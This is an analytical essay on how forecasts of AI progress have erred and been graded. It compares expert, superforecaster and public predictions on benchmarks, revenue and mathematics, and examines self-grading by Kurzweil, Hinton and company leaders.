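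A reader's comment on the institute's article gives a reason for caution about the size of the advance. The set had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points, so the gap between 14% and 33% was only three problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The forecast was still wrong by its own rules, which count the best score on any set, but the five-year error makes the advance look larger than it was.

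The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon need a similar check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which respondents forecast how long a programming task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

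On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This beat the public's median forecast but was 18 minutes short of the experts'. Todd writes that most people had expected three hours and that AI reached it in April, presumably going by the model's release, but this fits only the public's median. The experts' forecast had not yet failed in the spring, though it was probably too slow as well, since in October Todd considered six hours by the end of the year on track.

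These figures also complicate Todd's ranking. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on FrontierMath, and superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on time horizons than experts did. The evidence that superforecasters expected slower progress than experts comes mainly from an earlier contest.

### Olympiad gold and famous open problems

That contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions between June and October 2022. One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts had given it 8.6%.

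The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups' median dates were therefore later than July 2025, but these percentages can't show how many years later. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters' forecast scores 0.95 and the experts' scores 0.84. Guessing 50% would have scored 0.25.

The largest error, measured in years, comes from a survey of AI researchers. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd gives their median as about 2054. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents. The item referred to long-standing unsolved problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem", one of seven for which a foundation offers a prize. VentureBeat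 reported a median wait of 27 years, which points to about 2050. The researchers' date therefore moved about four years later while AI was improving.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem. MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* reports that the company used an internal model and about 10,000 AI agents, and that the work took days and cost millions of dollars. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, Brune and van Erven (2026) list the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among the problems that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI. The researchers who forecast a wait of about 30 years were about 28 years too late.

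The 2054 date comes from combining survey responses, and no respondent had to name it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each response and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The wording also leaves some room for interpretation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* mentions a significant AI contribution to the unit distance problem by July 2026, which a generous grader might count. Neither the method of analysis nor the grading matters much to an error of 28 years.

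*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a common criticism of such surveys, that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would make dates too early, which is the opposite of the error seen here. The review also warns that changes in question wording can produce very different answers, which is a more serious problem for forecasts this far ahead.

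LEAP's experts came closer in 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. Their forecasts differ from the researchers' survey partly because LEAP's question also counts assistance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, five expert mathematicians judge what counts as substantial help. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by December 2027.

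### Revenue, work and public opinion

Company revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd's figure for July was already $100 billion, so the forecast was at least five months too late.

AI Digest's survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, had a similar result a year earlier. Its 421 respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady rate from there, it passed $16 billion in August, almost five months before the forecast date. Respondents saw an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2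 billion.

An outdated starting figure matters more for AI use at work. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, compared with an actual 5.7%. LEAP's respondents had seen a starting value of 2%, but a later version of the study that value came from implied 4.1% for November 2024. If all these numbers measure the same thing, forecasters underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth, expecting it to double when it grew by about 40%.

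Todd and most other forecasters expected AI's effects on the wider economy to appear slowly, and by October 2026 there had been no large effect on GDP or employment. Forecasts of public concern were too early. The AI Digest respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

An older set of forecasts shows much the same split. In 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published an analysis of 69 resolved AI questions from a Metaculus contest. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could have been chance. Across all the questions, there was no bias in either direction.

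### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18. Their forecasts were therefore zero to 12 months too early, and the pace multiplier was between 1 and 0.33, meaning that events took up to three times as long as the leaders said. The experts' forecast for 75% on FrontierMath was too late by a factor of about six, and the researchers' mathematics forecast was too late by a factor of about 17.

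This comparison makes the leaders' forecasts look somewhat better than they were. Todd fitted the rule after seeing what had happened, and a range from "on time" to "three times as long" is easy to satisfy. The leaders also gave no test for many of their statements. Fortune (2025) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling 2025 "the year of AI agents", which no outcome could clearly refute. The forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, which a later section examines, is more specific but still hard to date.

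The rule is even less certain for longer forecasts. In October 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The end of 2027 was then 26 months away. If leaders are up to a year too early however far ahead they forecast, the latest date becomes the end of 2028. If events take up to three times as long as leaders predict, it becomes 2032. Six-month forecasts can't show which kind of error leaders make.

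### The errors side by side

The table puts these forecasts on one scale. A positive error means the forecast date was too late, and ≈ marks an interpolated date. For a forecast made over several weeks or months, the lead time starts at the middle of that period.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast date | Predicted date | Actual date | Error (years) | Error as share of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
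| LEAP experts | 31% on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | Up to +0.1 | Up to 31% |
| LEAP experts | 55% on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 1 Jan 2028 | ≈ Mar 2026 | +1.8 | 74% |
| LEAP experts | 75% on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 1 Jan 2031 | ≈ June 2026 | +4.5 | 83% |
| LEAP public | 50% on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 1 Jan 2031 | ≈ Feb 2026 | +4.9 | 89% |
| Todd | 94% on FrontierMath | Aug 2025 | ≈ Oct 2030 | Sept 2026 | +4.1 | 79% |
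| LEAP experts | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro | Nov–Dec 2025 | End of 2030 | Dec 2025 | +5.0 | 99% |
| LEAP public | Three-hour time horizon | Apr–May 2026 | End of 2026 | 8 May 2026 | +0.6 | 97% |
| AI researchers | Famous mathematics problem | Dec 2024 | ≈ 2054 | Sept 2026 | +28 | 94% |
| AI Digest respondents | $16 billion revenue | ≈ Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | ≈ Aug 2025 | +0.4 | 41% |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion revenue | Not stated | End of 2026 | By July 2026 | At least +0.4 | Unknown |
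| Company leaders, by Todd's rule | Various | Various | 6 months ahead | 6 to 18 months ahead | 0 to −1 | 0 to −200% |

The last column divides by the predicted wait instead of the actual one, which reverses the asymmetry of the relative error for flood peaks. If a forecast puts the event too late, its error in this column can never exceed 100%, so the researchers' 28 years and the public's eight months look almost equally bad.

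### Counting only what has already happened

Most of the deadlines in the table are still in the future, so Hoga and Lehmann's "surprisingly early bias" fully applies here. The 2023 researcher survey covered 39 tasks, and a grader who looks only at the tasks that AI has already completed will find that most of their forecast dates were too late.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, although the selection wasn't entirely one-sided. Three of Todd's own forecasts for the panel were within the stated range, and two were much too slow. A forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

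The AI Digest survey is a fairer test because its questions were fixed in advance and their deadlines have all passed. Of its five benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research (forecast 1.1, actual 1.13). It was too low by 20 points for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and by less for OSWorld, but too high for SWE-bench Verified. Forecasts were also too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Overall, the forecasters showed only a mild tendency to expect too little.

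These respondents weren't typical, however. The organizers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Forecasters with a different outlook did worse on the tournament's questions, which were also fixed in advance. On the Olympiad and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

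So at least superforecasters and typical experts still tend to expect too little of AI in a fairer selection of forecasts. The errors of four or five years in the table are a poor guide to how much they underestimate it on average.

Forecasts can also be too early on FrontierMath, the benchmark that produced some of the largest errors. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a combined forecast of 65.7% from 15 people in early 2025. The actual score was 25 points lower, and by the straight-line method AI reached 65.7% about four months after the deadline. The group was small, but its error shows that forecasters did not all err in the same direction.

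### One mistake counted many times

The errors in the table are far from independent. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problem all test mathematical reasoning, and better models tend to score higher on coding too. A forecaster who made the single mistake of underestimating reasoning models would have predicted dates that were too late for all of these.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If *n* errors have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information on the average error as

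*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, but even a modest one would leave very little independent evidence. Adding more respondents doesn't help, because all 339 experts faced the same run of events.

Todd's explanation fits this account. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, which made all of those forecasts too slow. Todd also repeatedly added percentage points where multiplying would have been better. On many benchmarks, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%.

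### Whether the winners will keep winning

A forecaster who always expects fast progress would have done well in 2026 without knowing anything about AI. The 2025 results support that approach less. Among the AI Digest respondents, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could have been chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a longer record, with 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, despite the gap between them on AI. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such baselines. The median of everyone's forecasts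 was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, including those from AI. Someone who correctly expected Olympiad gold by 2025 may have understood AI better than others, but that success is weak evidence that their forecast for 2050 is right.

LEAP's newer forecasts will show whether its members have adjusted. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% success by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. If Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 proves right, all three dates could again be too late.

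## Forecasters who grade themselves

People who grade their own forecasts have a reason to be lenient, and leniency is easy to justify when a predicted event happens late. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts handle this. Over nearly 20 years, he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people paid to advise or comment on politics and economics, and he published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Tetlock scored them on calibration and on discrimination, which is high when an expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Cato Unbound's *About this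 Issue* compares many of the experts to a chimp throwing darts, and the average expert did barely better than chance.

Tetlock did that scoring himself, so the experts couldn't soften it. In another part of the study, he asked the experts in advance how confident they were in their own view, and how likely each outcome was under that view and under a rival one. Once the outcome was known, he asked how far it had changed their minds. CXO Advisory explains that he compared their answers with the change that Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief, gives for their earlier estimates.

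Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that a government is about to collapse. The expert gives a collapse within five years a 90% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if a rival theory is right. Five years later the government is still in power, an outcome with a 10% chance under the expert's theory and 70% under the rival. The expert's confidence in the theory should now be

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36

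which is a drop of 44 points. Tetlock found that experts moved much less than this. He divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. After a failed forecast, foxes moved 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs moved 19%. In the example, the fox would still be 54% sure of the theory and the hedgehog 72%.

### "Only the timing was off"

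The experts defended their failed forecasts in seven ways:

- The forecast depended on a condition that never came about, such as a change of policy.
- An outside shock interfered.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- The event is still coming, and only the timing was off.
- Politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
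- The forecast was sound, but an unlikely outcome happened anyway.

Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did, and the experts who relied on them most changed their minds least. This correlation doesn't show whether the excuses kept people from learning or whether stubborn people look for excuses. But the experts applied the defences unevenly, since those whose forecasts had come true rarely said they had almost been wrong.

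The timing defence is especially hard to refute because future events can still prove it right. An expert who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada by a certain year can keep saying that it will leave eventually, and no vote against leaving can disprove that.

Sometimes the defence is correct. A forecaster may understand why something will happen but have little idea when. Suppose the expert in the example had said beforehand that, even if the theory was right, the government had only a 50% chance of falling within five years, because the pressure on it might take a decade to build. Its survival would then lower the expert's confidence in the theory from 80% to just 74%. This expert can fairly say that the date was the weak part of the forecast, because they admitted the uncertainty beforehand and accepted that it made the forecast less impressive. An expert who had said 90%, and who later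 remembers the date as a rough guess, is changing the forecast after the fact.

### Kurzweil's 86%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. Forgiving the lateness of those 12 raised his success rate from 78% to 86%. He was still quoting both figures in an interview with Fortune (2017).

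Kurzweil defends the allowance with an example. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, it must be taken for a human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been right, since his critics say he is off by centuries. This is a sound comparison between forecasters. Counting from 2002, the wait would be 31 years instead of 27, a pace multiplier of 0.87, and Kurzweil would score far better on the CRPS than anyone who had said 2100. But the example only shows that he would have been closer than his critics, and his forecast would still have been four years early.

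Kurzweil had a similar argument about supercomputers. He had predicted a machine capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. One critic called this "laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was a few years off, because IBM was already building such a machine for 2012. Both were describing the same error, the critic in terms of speed and Kurzweil in years. The amplitude error was large, because IBM's design was nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer in the world when Kurzweil wrote. But supercomputer speeds were growing so quickly that an eightfold gap could still amount to only a few years.

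The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing is weaker when the predicted date keeps moving. Luu, who has assessed the records of several well-known futurists, points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that by 2011 medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, he had moved the date to 2029, which made it 18 years later than the date he gave 15 years earlier.

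### What outside graders found

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a different random order, so that people who stopped early wouldn't all cover the same ones. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. They rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings.

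Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. 34 people made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. The assessors included Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Graders | Year predicted | Predictions | Lateness allowed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | None | 78% |
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | A year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | Two years | 42% |
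| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | Two years | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | None | 24% |

Lateness explains very little of the 44-point gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the first volunteers' 42%. Armstrong had told the volunteers to accept anything that was true by 2011, about the same allowance Kurzweil gave himself. Even if they had all ignored that instruction, lateness could account for only 8 points, the amount that accepting late predictions added to Kurzweil's own figure.

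Part of the gap may also come from how the graders divided up the book. Kurzweil's count varied, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports a version in which he rated 102 of 108 predictions, or 94%, correct or essentially correct. Armstrong's list had 25 more statements than the list of 147. If all 25 were false and Kurzweil graded the rest correctly, his success rate would be 127 out of 172, or 74%. That would explain 12 points of the gap and leave 32 that depend on how people read the words and what they believed about the technology of the time. This estimate is rough because Armstrong divided the text differently and didn't just add 25 statements. The real disagreement may be wider, because "weakly true" probably covers much of what Kurzweil called "partially correct", and counting those would raise his figure to 98%.

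He justified some of his grades by stretching the wording of his predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings, and he marked this correct, citing iPods worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. For the prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, he counted the printer on the desk and suggested that a processor with four cores was four computers. He rated that prediction only "essentially correct", so some of the 8 points for lateness also depended on a generous reading.

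Kurzweil objects that critics judge words from the 1990s by today's product categories and don't know what is already on sale. The second objection has some merit, because a volunteer who had never heard of a display that projects images onto the retina would probably mark that prediction false. Armstrong also told volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood and whether that reader could have profited from believing it, and not to give unclear statements the benefit of the doubt. So part of the 32-point gap comes from the volunteers' strict reading rather than Kurzweil's generous one. Kurzweil's reading still seems generous in the jacket example, because a reader in 1999 would hardly have pictured a jacket with pockets.

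The 2019 results raise a different problem with forgiving lateness. Some readers thought Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If he is always ten years too early, his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. If progress is half as fast as he expects, they should come true by 2039, 40 years after he made them instead of 20. Most of the predictions describe things that stay true once they become true, so his score should keep rising, and a grader who sets no limit on lateness will eventually count many of them as hits.

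Some late forecasts will also come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but seemed to come true in 2020 because of the pandemic. A grader who forgives one year of lateness would count both as hits. But Kurzweil had expected better technology to bring the change about, so the usual argument for forgiving a late forecast, that the forecaster understood the cause, doesn't apply.

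### A report that counts late as wrong

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions but makes no allowance for lateness. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

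A prediction counts as a partial if it got the right event at the wrong size, got the right trend with the wrong company, or set a threshold that events nearly reached. Counting each partial as half a hit made little difference until the latest round. It raised the success rate from 53% to 59% for predictions from 2018 to 2024, but from 20% to 45% for those made in 2025, which produced two hits, five partials and three misses. Because the authors award partials themselves, they advise readers to treat them "with appropriate suspicion."

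They find that their misses have more to do with timing than with direction. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. That was also a miss after a year, though spending later passed that amount. They refuse to change either grade, arguing that a forecast must be capable of being wrong about timing.

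Their refusal to count late predictions as hits can lower their score considerably. If 12 of the 23 misses were merely late, counting them as hits would raise the strict success rate from 48% to 65%, twice the gain Kurzweil got from his "essentially correct" category. The rule is reasonable for predictions with a one-year deadline, since people who read an annual report presumably want to know about the coming year.

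Grading forecasts strictly by their dates gives an event that arrives three years late the same grade as one that never arrives, although the two call for different corrections. A forecaster whose events come late should adjust the dates, while one whose events never come should question the theory behind them. Forecasters could still count each late event as a miss but add the date on which it eventually happened, so that readers could see how late it was.

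Neither 48% nor 57% measures skill, because the predictions had no probabilities attached and nobody has scored a baseline on the same list. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong baseline because most of their predictions are about unusual events. Luu's results support this. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, which is a good way to win bets but gives little information about what will change.

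### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. According to The New Republic, he added that it might take ten.

The number of radiologists has grown instead. The Mayo Clinic has 400, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. An economist told Fortune (2026) that the number in the United States had risen by about 10% in ten years and that there was still a "huge shortage".

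Hinton reconsidered the forecast in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the *New York Times* he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton amended both what he predicted and when it was due, and a forecast that its author can adjust in both ways is very hard to refute. The narrower claim may well be right, and the number of radiologists is a poor test of it because radiologists do more than read images. But Hinton had also given advice that only made sense if the need for radiologists was about to fall. Over the following ten years it rose, so on that point he was wrong about the direction as well as the timing. He had fairly acknowledged in advance that it might take ten years, but those ten years ended in 2026.

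The timing also mattered most to the people Hinton was addressing. The New Republic writer, who works in radiology, knows people who chose other careers because of predictions like this one. If AI does replace radiologists in 2045, a student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 will have given up most of a career in the specialty.

### Which safeguards help

Having someone else grade the forecasts removes the incentive to be lenient, but outside graders disagree with one another. One group of volunteers gave Kurzweil 42%, and another, with nearly the same instructions, gave him 30%. Luu gave him 7%, using a list of predictions from Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence for the 86%.

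Success rates depend largely on how graders treat predictions with several parts. One reader who required every part to be right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10% to 20%, while Armstrong had found more than 50%. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, all three will be right only 34% of the time, but a grader who scores the parts separately will report 70% on average. Outside graders therefore need a fixed list of predictions, split into parts before anyone knows the outcomes.

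A scorecard also needs a fair way of choosing which forecasts to include. Kurzweil complains that one critic discussed three of his accurate predictions and five supposedly false ones, and ignored more than a hundred others. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, a public scorecard from the AI Forecast Ledger, covers the "loudest" predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of its 12 forecasts had been settled and only one, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Bold claims attract attention, so a list of the loudest predictions will probably make forecasters look worse than a random sample would.

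Hiding the forecaster's name should prevent graders from favouring people they admire. None of the Kurzweil assessments did this, so they can't show how much difference it makes. Hiding the name would do little for a forecast as famous as Hinton's, which most graders would recognise from the wording. The AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts blind, and both agreed that Hinton's forecast had failed. But they applied the ledger's own rule, under which the forecast was correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. Their agreement doesn't show that this is the right reading of what Hinton said.

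One of Armstrong's readers proposed a direct test of leniency. Some graders would see the original prediction, such as "most portable computers do not have keyboards", and others would see its opposite. If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second call their version true, the total is 115%, and the extra 15 points measure the graders' tendency to agree with whatever statement they see.

Using several graders reduces the effect of any one person's judgement. In the 2019 assessment, the grades for a typical statement had a standard deviation of 0.97 on the five-point scale, whereas an even spread over all five points would give 1.4. With about 29 grades per statement, the average was probably accurate to within about 0.2 points. The 2009 assessment had only about three grades per statement, so if its graders disagreed by a similar amount, each average would have been uncertain by more than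 half a point.

Disagreement among graders also helps identify badly worded predictions. The graders were most divided over whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", and they all agreed that five predictions were false, including one about three-dimensional images in phone calls. But graders who share a bias will also agree. Armstrong found his volunteers on two internet forums, and recruiting more people from the same forums would not have corrected for any shared bias.

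Kurzweil's published justifications let other people check his reasoning, and without them nobody would know about the jacket. They did not make him a stricter grader, as he explained his grades at length and still arrived at 86%. The State of AI Report also publishes a reason for every grade, and the AI Forecast Ledger keeps a history of changes. The history for Hinton's forecast shows that the ledger withdrew its first verdict after a day and issued a new one a week later, with evidence attached.

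A grader can also say in advance what would change a verdict. In mid-2026, a forecast-tracker did this when it graded eight claims from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rated three claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The claim it rated wrong was that open-source models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead; the tracker estimated that open models were only three to six months behind. It would change the verdict back to "open" if that gap grew to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

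This condition makes it harder for the grader to change the standard later, much as a tolerance window does when it is set beforehand. Even so, the gap could triple from six months to 18 without changing the verdict. The condition also came two years after the essay, when the grader had already seen most of the evidence and had to choose between two readings. The grader acknowledged that Aschenbrenner was still right if he meant only that the very best models would remain proprietary. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it, and a reader promptly objected that this was not a clear miss. Only Aschenbrenner could have prevented that dispute, by writing the condition into the essay in 2024.

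## Forecasts too vague to date

A grader can't measure a timing error without knowing when the event happened, and a vaguely worded forecast can fit several events with different dates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made such a forecast on 10 March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of the talk, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and thought "we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

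The deadline for the 90% was therefore 10 September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, how to measure it, or whether to include code that nobody uses. He was answering a question about jobs, which suggests he meant all the code that people are paid to write. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was describing Anthropic's own experience.

Journalists soon made his wording more definite. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast.

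### When AI reached 90%

The best early evidence about Anthropic is Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), written seven months after the forecast and based on public statements and conversations with employees. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into shared codebases at Anthropic, and about 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counted, including single-use scripts.

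Amodei had just told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

Anthropic later published official figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Company leaders had been citing 90% or more, as did an executive quoted by TechSpot, but according to a footnote, their figure included scripts and experimental code. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. If the May and September figures measure the same thing, Claude's share of merged code probably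 passed 90% between those months.

Other companies were further behind. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's share as 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The same article reports that 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports an AI-generated share of 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

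| Reading | When AI reached 90% | How much too early the forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | By October 2025 | About six weeks at most |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably between fall 2025 and mid-2026 | Up to about nine months |
| All merged code at Anthropic | Between May and September 2026 | 8 to 13 months |
| New code at Google | Not by April 2026 | At least 7 months |
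| All code everywhere | Almost certainly not by October 2026 | At least 13 months |

The forecast could be read in so many ways that people could reach opposite verdicts while agreeing on the facts. The AI Forecast Ledger lists it as missed. Soon after the deadline, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile", although its author had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it.

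The twelve-month forecast is even harder to grade, because "may" is compatible with any outcome. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that, by January 2026, AI had been writing all the code for Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, for more than two months. The company-wide share was still below 100%.

### What a share of code measures

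Even after choosing a company, the grader has to choose a unit, such as lines of code or commits (the batches in which programmers save their work). Suppose people make nine commits of 10 lines each and an AI system makes one of 810 lines. The AI has written 90% of the lines but made 10% of the commits.

It also matters whether anyone uses the code. In an answer to The Information, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but such a gap is plausible because people discard much of what AI writes.

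AI systems also tend to use more lines for the same job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a trial in which programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as equivalent human code, then AI that writes 90% of the lines does only 83% of the work.

The total amount of code has also grown. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer still wrote as many lines by hand as before and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be seven eighths, or 87.5%. That fits the company's figure of more than 80%, so the share alone can't show that AI has replaced any human coding. Cherny's case suggests that it has replaced a lot, but people who took the forecast as a warning about jobs would need a different measure.

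### Every task or every occupation

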